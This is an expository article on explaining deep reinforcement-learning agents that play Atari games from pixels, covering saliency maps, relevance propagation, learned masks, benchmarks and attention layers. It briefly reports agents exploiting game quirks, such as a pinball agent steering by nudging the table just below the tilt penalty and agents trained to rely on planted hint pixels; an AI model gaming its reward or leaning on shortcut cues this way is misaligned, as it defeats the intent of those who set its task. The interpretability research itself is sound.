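# Explaining deep reinforcement-learning agents that act on pixels: importance maps, attention, learned features, concepts and state summaries

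## What a pixel-trained agent sees and what explaining it requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and its environment returns a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network. If the observation is an image from a screen or a camera, the network must turn thousands of pixel values into a single action.

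A person watching such an agent might say that it moved its paddle down because the ball was dropping. But neither the pixel values nor the network's weights are labeled "ball" or "paddle", so anyone explaining the agent has to connect these numbers to those words without making anything up.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first deep network that learned to control something directly from raw images. They used seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. The network outscored an expert human player on three of them, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists as Breakout, Enduro and Pong. In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen knock a ball back and forth. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and the game's program moves the other. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when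 the agent misses and 0 on every other step. The first side to reach 21 points wins.

### Rewards, values and the network

The stroke that wins a point in Pong happens many frames before the ball leaves the screen. An agent that cared only about the next reward would learn nothing from it, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come with later ones counting for less:

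$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a point earned 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point earned now.

The policy $\pi$ maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ if the agent keeps following $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. When the ball is about to pass just below the paddle, the Q-value of "down" is much higher than that of "up". When the ball is at the other end of the screen, the two values are nearly equal because the agent has time to correct either move.

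Mnih and colleagues trained their network to estimate the Q-values of the best possible policy, which obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. Training samples steps from a store of past play and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate for the action taken and the right-hand side of the equation. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Actor-critic agents instead output a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value function (the critic). The parts of the screen that affect the critic's estimate may differ from those that affect the choice of action, so an explanation has to specify which output it is about.

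*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used a typical actor-critic agent. A preprocessing step turns each frame grey, halves its resolution and crops it to 80 by 80 values between 0 and 1. The frame then passes through four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters. A filter is a 3-by-3 grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so each filter produces a smaller image, called a channel, with high values where its pattern occurs. From the second layer on, each filter covers all the channels of the layer below. The filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the side length at each layer, from 80 to 40, 20, 10 and then 5. The fourth layer therefore produces 32 channels of 5 by 5, or 800 numbers, each of which depends on a patch of the input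 up to 31 pixels wide. These go into an LSTM, a layer that carries 256 numbers from one time step to the next, and a last layer turns the 256 numbers into one score per action and one estimate of value.

### From memory to picture to action

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software most researchers use to run Atari games. An Atari screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and each pixel takes one of 128 colours, so a frame comes to 33,600 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits. The console that draws it has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, so a frame is about 230 times the size of that memory.

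The extra data in the image adds almost nothing about the state of play, because a fixed program of 2 to 4 kilobytes on the cartridge produces every picture from what the memory holds. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the console in software to test explanation methods on it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* points out that the console's processor writes colours and shapes to a graphics chip while the television's beam sweeps the screen, so the machine does not store a finished image.

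A Pong player needs to know even less. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, went through commented program code for 22 games to find which bytes hold which quantities. For Pong they label six quantities: the position of the agent's paddle, the two coordinates of the ball, the position of the opponent's paddle and the two scores. Together with the ball's velocity, these cover most of what a person would mention in describing a rally.

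An agent that reads the game's memory has less information to process than one that reads the screen, but it doesn't necessarily play better, and it isn't necessarily easier to understand. Bellemare and colleagues trained one learner on the bits of memory and others on four encodings of the screen. The memory version did best on 8 of 55 games, while the best screen encoding, which records the colours present in each tile of a coarse grid and how they pair up, did best on 17. They concluded that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the bits. The comparison is weak evidence for Pong, because these were simple linear learners and all of them lost at it by about 19 points or more. However, *Marti-5* (2025), which describes an agent that learns Pong from memory, reports the same tendency for deep networks and gives a similar reason: the screen keeps spatial relations explicit.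 Memory is also hard for people to interpret, and Anand and colleagues had to look up the bytes in the code to find out what they meant.

So the difficulty lies mostly in the form of the input. When the ball moves up by one pixel, one number changes in the game's memory. On the screen, a few pixels along the ball's upper edge change to the ball's colour and a few along its lower edge change back to the background colour, but no pixel holds the ball's height. An agent given the numbers in memory could tell whether the ball is above the paddle by comparing two of them, whereas an agent given the screen has to recognise a pattern over 6,400 grey values, and the pattern differs for every pair of ball and paddle positions.

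The console renders the game state (the variables it keeps) as an image, the agent's network maps the image to an action, and the action leads to the next game state. The agent receives only the image, but people's explanations are about the game state. People explain with concepts, meaning properties and relations that they have words for and can check in an image, and they recognize these so quickly that their explanations leave out the image itself.

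Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on objects. They built a platform game with a key, a door, ladders and enemies, redrew it in several ways without changing the rules, and had 120 people play each version. The original took 1.8 minutes on average. Replacing the objects with plain coloured blocks raised the average to 4.3 minutes, and adding decoy blocks everywhere, so that the real objects no longer stood out, raised it to 7.7. When the redrawing hid every visual cue to what the objects were, what they were for and which ones were alike, the average was 20 minutes. They also compared people with a reinforcement-learning agent on a simpler pair of games. People needed about 3,000 key presses for the ordinary version and 6,500 for the redrawn one, while the agent needed about 4 million for either. The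 redrawing didn't slow the agent because it had started with no knowledge of objects. This comparison measures learning speed for one algorithm on one pair of games, and leaves open whether a trained network ends up representing something like objects.

Atari games are convenient for studying this because researchers can inspect half of the chain, from game state to picture. They can read, save, restore or alter the game state, then see how the picture and the action change. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and researchers can also intervene on the pixels or the network's activations. The other half of the chain, from picture to action, has no commented program code to consult.

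### Decisions that depend on one another

Much of the work on explaining neural networks was developed for image classifiers, which assign a label to a single picture. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues explain why these methods fall short for agents. Applied to a policy network, the methods can show which features of the input influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim or how the agent will deal with the consequences. A map of the pixels that mattered when the paddle moved down does not show whether the agent was simply meeting the ball or setting up a steep return. There are also many decisions to explain. Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act on every fifth frame, or twelve times a second, which makes up to 3,600 decisions in a five-minute game.

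*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) stresses that a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, which the agent needs to know to position the paddle. Mnih and colleagues solved this by stacking the last four frames into one input of 84 by 84 by 4 values. Hausknecht and Stone instead gave their network one frame at a time and used an LSTM to remember earlier frames. The network still played Pong well when they blanked out each frame with probability one half, and some single units in the LSTM responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. Both solutions make it harder to explain which part of the image mattered, because an explanation for stacked frames must also identify the frame, and part of the cause of an action by a network with memory may not be in the current image at all.

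A classifier is tested on a fixed collection of images, but an agent's own actions determine which images it sees next. Mnih and colleagues point out that if an agent prefers to move left, scenes from the left-hand side come to dominate its training data, and that the data shifts when the preference changes. Explanations also depend on the agent's behaviour, so one that fits the frames from its usual games may fail when a small change in behaviour leads somewhere new. Researchers therefore have to decide whose play will supply their frames. Anand and colleagues, for instance, collected one set from an agent that acted at random and another from a trained agent that they forced to take a random action a fifth of the time.

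### Fidelity and comprehensibility

An explanation can be false of the agent or useless to the person who reads it, and either can happen without the other. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) defines fidelity as how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour, and comprehensibility as how well a human can understand the explanation.

The complete list of a network's weights has perfect fidelity, because anyone who carried out the arithmetic would reproduce every action exactly. But for the standard Atari Q-network with six possible actions, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the list contains 1,687,206 numbers, and nobody would learn from reading it why the agent moved the paddle down. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* gives an example of the opposite extreme, an explanation that just shows the unmodified input,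 which is easy to understand but gives no information about the model.

Most failures are less obvious than that. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers believed an easily understood explanation, that the agent lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They then computed heat maps of the regions that affected the agent's outputs, and found that while it was lining up the shot, almost nothing except its own paddle mattered, not even the ball. Their revised explanation was that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. This explanation has the advantage of drawing on the agent's outputs as well as its visible moves, but it is still an interpretation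 of heat maps.

The episode also shows that the word "fidelity" is ambiguous. The luring story may well have predicted the agent's moves, but it seems not to have matched the computation that produced them. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates these two senses. It uses "faithfulness" for how well an explanation reflects the model's decision process, and "fidelity" more narrowly, for methods that build an approximate copy of the model and assume that a closer copy also reaches its outputs in a similar way. That assumption can fail, so a claim of high fidelity means little unless we know how fidelity was measured. Comprehensibility also needs a measure, and the same survey suggests considering the explanation's size, whether each part makes sense by itself, and whether a person who has only the explanation can predict the model's output.

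Fidelity is the harder of the two to establish. A user study can show whether people understand an explanation, but for a deep network we usually have no independent record of the true mechanism to check the explanation against. Maier and colleagues warn that an explanation can be plausible, confident and wrong with no way to tell.

### Explaining afterwards and building to be read

*TREX* (2026) summarises the most common division of methods, between post hoc and intrinsic explanation. Post hoc explanation applies a separate method to interpret an already trained agent, usually an opaque network. Intrinsic explanation restricts the agent from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program. The other usual distinction is scope, with local explanations covering a single decision and global explanations covering the whole policy.

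Beyond this, the field has no standard way to classify explanation methods. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of interactions or one action. Milani and colleagues, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), divide methods into those that find the features behind an action, those that trace behaviour to the training process or the task, and those that describe long-term behaviour. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group methods by whether the explanation focuses on features of the observation, critical time steps, influential training data or the model itself.

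Post hoc explanation leaves the agent's performance unchanged, but the explanation is separate from the agent and may not match it. One example is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. Even when the surrogate is a decision tree that anyone can read, it shows how the tree chooses actions, which is not necessarily how the network playing the game chooses them.

A readable agent closes that gap, since the explanation and the agent are the same object, but such an agent is harder to build for pixels. Even a short decision tree would not help if it tested single grey values, because "pixel 2,817 is brighter than 0.4" doesn't refer to anything in the game. Greydanus and colleagues raise a related objection to older explanation methods, which relied on hand-made state features that people could understand. An agent that learns from images has no such features. A readable agent therefore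 needs a way to turn the image into named quantities first, for example a concept bottleneck, which is a layer of named concepts through which all information has to pass before the agent acts. The fidelity of this layer then has to be checked too, because a number labelled "ball height" may not follow the ball, or may also carry other information.

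## Importance maps computed from a trained agent

The most common way to explain an agent that plays from pixels is to draw an importance map, or saliency map, which scores how strongly each region of the observation affects one of the agent's outputs. Researchers compute the map after the agent is trained (post hoc) and usually show it as a tint over the game screen. They have to choose which output to explain and what counts as an effect on it, and most disagreements about these maps come from one of these two choices.

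### Gradients

The simplest effect to measure is the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when a single pixel changes. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it as a straight-line approximation. Near a particular observation $s_0$, the Q-value of an action behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels:

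$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{T}s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

The map shows the weights $w$. If a pixel's weight is 3, making that pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.03. One backward pass through the network gives every pixel's weight, so these maps take little compute. Many papers call them Jacobian maps, after the Jacobian, the full table of derivatives.

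A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the pixels, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if an object, such as the ball, weren't there. Greydanus and colleagues also object that a step along the gradient tends to move the image away from those the game can produce, and they found the resulting maps hard to read.

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared several kinds of gradient-based map by eye on Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. Plain gradients mixed the important objects with noise. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave the steadiest maps. However, Adebayo and colleagues had reported in 2018 that for image classifiers this method largely redraws the edges in the picture, even after the network's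 weights were scrambled. Rosynski and colleagues dispute that for game-playing agents, partly because their maps looked different for well-trained and badly trained agents, but that visual comparison is a weaker test than scrambling the weights.

### Blurring a patch or masking an object

The alternative is to change the image by a visible amount and run the agent again. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small region at a time. For the frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

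$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t,\sigma_A=3)\odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. $A$ is a copy of the frame under a Gaussian blur of width 3. $M$ is a soft round spot centred on $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25, so it fades over roughly 5 pixels from nearly 1 in the middle towards 0. The formula puts the blurred copy in the middle of the spot and keeps the sharp frame elsewhere. When the spot lands on the ball in Pong, the ball smears out and its position becomes uncertain.

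The agent then processes both frames. Its scores for the actions, or logits, can be any number, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The importance of the location is half the squared change in the logits $\pi_u$:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. Suppose an agent with two actions has logits (2.0, 1.0) for the sharp frame and (1.5, 1.2) for the blurred one. The changes are −0.5 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.29, and the score is half of that, 0.145. Greydanus and colleagues computed this score at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen. They made a second map for the critic using the value estimate instead of the logits.

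The formula can understate importance in two cases. Blurring an area of one flat colour changes nothing, so the area scores zero even if the agent's choice depends on its being empty. The blur also affects only the latest frame, so an object can score low because the LSTM still holds its position from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately by shrinking the LSTM's stored values by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they warn that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

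Iyer and colleagues masked whole objects instead. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template picture across the screen, a standard technique called template matching. It paints the object over with the background colour to get a new observation $s_o$, and takes the difference

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Unlike the squared score, this number has a sign. A positive $w$ means that the Q-value falls when the object disappears, so Iyer and colleagues call the object "good" for the agent, and an object with a negative $w$ "bad". In Ms. Pac-Man, the resulting map shows shaded pellets, ghosts and cherries, which are easier to read than scattered pixels. But somebody must supply the object templates, and the map can only show objects that have one.

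### Effects on the chosen action

The blur score can be high for a region that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose blurring a region moves the logits from (2, 1) to (3, 2). Each logit changes by 1, so the score is 1, nearly seven times the 0.145 in the earlier example. But softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is still 1, so the agent chooses the first action with probability 0.73 both before and after. In the earlier example, that probability fell from 0.73 to 0.57.

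*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap two black pieces. Removing White's queen makes every white move worse, so both the blur-style score and object masking mark the queen as important, although it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn also changes the policy, because it makes a different bishop move more attractive, but this has no bearing on the move Stockfish played.

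Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both kinds of effect. It applies softmax to the Q-values and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ drops when a feature disappears:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

A change that hits all actions equally leaves $\Delta p$ at zero, which takes care of the queen. For the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the remaining ones, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between the results before and after. This is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are the same. The final score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

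$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

SARFA reverses the ranking of the two examples above if their values are treated as Q-values. The uniform shift scores 0, and the change from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.5, 1.2) scores 0.27.

The second filter is weaker than the description suggests. Take three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 1), and a feature whose removal raises only the second action, giving (2, 2, 1). The chosen action's own Q-value hasn't moved, so this is a pawn-like case and the score ought to be low. But $\Delta p$ is 0.154 because the shares must add up to 1, $K$ is 0.90, and the score comes out at 0.263, against 0.267 with no penalty at all. A harmonic mean stays close to its smaller part, so $K$ matters little until it gets down to the size of $\Delta p$. Even so, the combination seems to help in chess. On 100 puzzles for which three strong players had marked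 the important pieces, SARFA agreed with the players better than the two older scores did, and better than either of its own parts alone. (Agreement with experts does not measure fidelity.)

Maps of the critic or of a Q-value are still valid, but they show something different. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network that splits into two streams. One estimates the value $V(s)$ of the situation, and the other estimates the advantage of each action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. In the racing game Enduro, the gradient map of the value stream highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The map of the advantage stream was nearly blank on an open road and lit up when a car was immediately ahead, which is when steering matters. A Q-value is the sum of the value and the advantage, so its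 map mixes what affects the value of the situation with what affects the advantage of the action.

Computing separate maps for the value and advantage streams can help find bugs. Rosynski and colleagues had an agent that scored more than 3,000 points and seemed to work properly. The separate maps showed orderly gradients for the advantage stream but strong, chaotic ones for the value stream, which led them to two programming errors in the value stream that were not apparent from the score.

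### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself, without asking how it would change. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used it on Atari agents. The procedure starts from the output $f(x)$, for instance the Q-value of the chosen action, and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit $j$ splits its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

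$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

In the basic case, a contribution is the input unit's activation times the connecting weight. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$.

Relevance measures how much each pixel contributes to the current output, whereas a gradient measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed. Suppose a toy network outputs $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the first pixel looks more important, but the relevances are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second does.

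Under this rule, a black background in an Atari game could never receive relevance, because black pixels have the value 0 and contribute nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer, which splits relevance by the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. They also counted only positive contributions in the layers above. These choices are reasonable, but the map depends on them as well as on the agent.

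Their best-known case is Video Pinball. After long training, the maps showed relevance on the ball and a few scoring targets but none on the flippers. This matched recordings of play, in which the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. In Breakout, they summed the relevance of all the paddle's pixels at each time step and found that it fell sharply after a lost ball. The agent's behaviour supports the map, since the paddle was then half hidden at the screen's edge and the agent kept pressing right without effect. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* examines how well maps alone can support such accounts of strategy.

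### Masks the agent can act on

All the maps so far score pixels or regions and leave open whether the high-scoring ones would be enough for the agent to act on. A learned mask makes that the goal. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, trained a second network $g$ that looks at the observation and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the observation by this mask darkens the pixels with low numbers. With the agent $f$ frozen, they trained the mask on 50,000 recorded observations $s_i$ and actions $a_i$ to minimise

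$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert f\big(g(s_i)\odot s_i\big) - a_i\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert g(s_i)\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises any change in the action and the second penalises every pixel that stays visible. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the mask. For an agent driving a simulated car, the visible area narrowed to the inner sides of the lane markings close to the car.

Shi and colleagues then let the agent drive with only the masked picture. It earned a higher average return than with the full picture on nine of ten maps, which they count as evidence that the mask keeps what matters. But if masking left the agent's decisions unchanged, the returns would be about equal. The mask apparently also removed scenery that had been misleading the agent on maps it hadn't trained on, which improved its driving by changing its decisions.

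A recent version is VisionMask, by Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. It produces one mask $m_a$ for every action and fills the hidden pixels with a reference value $r$:

$$s_a = s\odot m_a + r\odot(1-m_a)$$

VisionMask's training rewards masks that lead the agent to the action it chose, and contrasts them with the masks for the other actions. It also favours masks whose hidden part, shown alone, leaves the agent with little preference between actions, and it limits the visible area. Fidelity is the share of test observations on which the agent picks the same action from the masked image as from the original. VisionMask reached 95.9 per cent on Super Mario Bros. and 98.7 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 16.9 and 46.1 per cent for the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues.

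That gap overstates the difference in quality, because VisionMask trains for almost exactly this test, while blur scores were never designed to be multiplied with an image. On a highway-driving task the older methods came much closer, with 92.7 per cent for blur maps and 97.6 for SARFA against 98.1 for VisionMask. VisionMask's training rule also leaves a loophole, because it is satisfied when the agent picks the right action with high confidence, even if the agent was nearly undecided on the full image. A mask network that sees the whole image could in principle find shapes that trigger an action without revealing the evidence for it.

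### A planted cue

To test importance maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues added a row of hint pixels to the top of every game frame, one per action, with the brightness marking the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which an agent could do by reading the hints and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. After 3 million frames, all the agents matched or beat human scores, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

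In all three games, the blur maps highlighted the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints and the game itself for the controls. Maier and colleagues point out that this is the only case in which the 2018 study verified its maps, and that the check worked because the researchers had added the hints themselves.

The test is good evidence that a blur map can expose an agent that cheats by relying on a planted cue. But this cue was easy to find because it was a small, isolated patch that fully determined the right answer. The comparison was also made by eye, without measuring how often a map would miss a cue or raise a false alarm. An agent that combines several weak cues from moving objects would be harder to expose.

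### Five methods on four games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind for reinforcement learning. They trained Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and tested five methods on 1,000 observations from each game. Besides blur maps and SARFA, they included three methods from image classification:

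- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a square of one colour across the image and records how much the Q-value of the chosen action drops.
- RISE applies many random masks and gives each pixel the average Q-value over the masks that leave it visible.
- LIME cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from which patches are visible.

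The first test scrambled the agent's weights, one layer after another from the output layer down, and compared the new maps with the original. Most maps changed a great deal, as they should if they reflect what the agent has learned. But blur maps changed too little when the test scrambled only the output layer, although that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the logits, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. This measurement supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues. LIME also did poorly on one of three similarity measures, probably because its patches have the same outlines whatever the agent's weights are.

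The second test, called insertion, starts from a completely covered image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2 per cent), beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured the Q-value and the advantage separately. These are their average areas when black covers the image, with randomly drawn maps for comparison:

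| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur map | SARFA | RISE | LIME (SLIC patches) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
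| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

As its design would suggest, SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME did best on both the advantage and the Q-value. Occlusion did best on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. The maps also show the difference between the two outputs. The other methods regularly marked the score display, which is a strong indicator of how the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did.

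The ranking did not hold when random noise covered the image instead of black. Random maps then scored higher on the advantage than all the methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Occlusion improved sharply when it used a grey square instead of a black one (from 0.54 to 2.98 on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man), but it then fell to about the level of random maps in the black version of the test. A method's score therefore depends partly on how closely its way of hiding pixels matches the test's. Scores also varied widely between observations, with a spread often larger than the average.

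### Measurements since 2021

The planted cue and the benchmark are early results on small networks and old games. Later work has tested a wider range of agents but has done less to settle how the methods rank. Zuo and colleagues repeated the insertion test in six environments, using the probability of the chosen action as the output, and added the reverse test, deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. VisionMask scored best on both tests in every environment, except on deletion in Super Mario Bros., where RISE narrowly beat it. On Ms. Pac-Man, the insertion scores were 62.8 per cent for VisionMask, 45.7 for RISE, 37.7 for LIME, 15.6 for SARFA and 14.2 for blur maps. In a 2021 study, SARFA had come first on the same game with the advantage as the output. The two studies differ in the agent, the output and the way they cover pixels, and neither shows which difference changed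 the ranking.

The choice of what replaces the covered pixels can by itself change the score a lot. When Zuo and colleagues varied only this reference value for VisionMask on Super Mario Bros., the insertion score was 67.5 per cent with the background colour, 56.9 with a blur and 51.7 with black. Black scored worst on insertion but best on deletion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which deals with medical images, lists the same weak points for such tests: how many pixels change at once, what replaces them, and which output the researcher measures.

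Since the tests disagree, some researchers check whether their findings hold across several methods. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used relevance propagation to follow how agents' reliance on different objects changes during training. They reproduced their key results with plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and blur maps. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one method's formula, but several methods can share a bias, for instance towards large or high-contrast objects.

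The stricter remedy is to use a system whose workings are already known. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can be traced from any pixel on the screen back to the bytes that produced it, and anyone can compare the result with the console's known design. So far they have published a qualitative study of the path from the joystick to the screen, which involves no trained network.

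## Attention layers built into the agent

An attention map shows the weights that one of the agent's layers places on different image locations while computing an action. Researchers compute importance maps from outside the agent, but they can read attention weights directly from it. This makes attention maps look more trustworthy, because no separate formula can misdescribe the agent. However, a location's weight is not the same as its effect on the action, and the difference between them depends on what comes before and after the attention layer.

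*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015) was an early attempt to put an attention layer into an Atari agent, and it tried both of the usual kinds, soft and hard. Soft attention gives every location some weight, whereas hard attention picks a few locations and drops the rest. As *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) explains, ordinary gradient training works for soft attention but not for hard attention. The obstacle is that a small change in the network's weights usually doesn't change which locations hard attention picks. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) note in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* that the 2015 agent scored well on Seaquest but below its baseline on Breakout.

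### Score, normalise, add up

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, use soft attention in its full form. Convolutional layers first turn the frame into a grid with a list of numbers at each location. The agent splits each list into a key $K_i$, used for matching, and a value $V_i$, which holds the content to pass on. A further list, the query $q$, specifies what to look for. The layer scores each location by multiplying query and key, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted values:

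$$e_i = \sum_l q_l K_{i,l}, \qquad A_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad a = \sum_i A_i V_i$$

In a simplified example, a Pong screen has only four locations. The first number in each key is high for ball-like patterns, and the second is high for paddle-like ones. The query is (3, 1), and each value is a height on the screen.

| Location | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
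|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.76 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Agent's paddle | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Opponent's paddle | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Empty bottom corner | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0 |

The answer is 8.8, close to the ball's height, and the attention map is the column of weights. The map leaves out the values, which also affect the answer. If the corner had held the value 100, it would have added nearly 4 to the answer despite its tiny weight. The sum also discards position, since shuffling the four rows gives the same answer. Mott and colleagues therefore attach to every key and value 64 numbers that encode its location.

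### Queries from memory

One agent with built-in attention computes four queries at each step, and each query produces an attention map over a 27 by 20 grid of locations. The queries come from an LSTM's state at the previous step, so they depend on what has happened so far and not on the current frame. The policy receives information from the frame only through the answers to these four queries. The maps usually cover the player, enemies and the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man, one map covers the paths ahead of the player.

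The layer did not generally lower game scores. Over 57 games, the attention agent's median score was 407 per cent of human level, compared with 285 per cent for a deeper network without attention. Results varied widely between games. The attention agent scored 547 per cent in Seaquest, where the deeper network scored 9 per cent, but only 12 per cent in Chopper Command, where the deeper network scored 5,885 per cent. Generating queries from memory also seems to help. When Mott and colleagues used fixed queries instead, scores fell in six of seven games.

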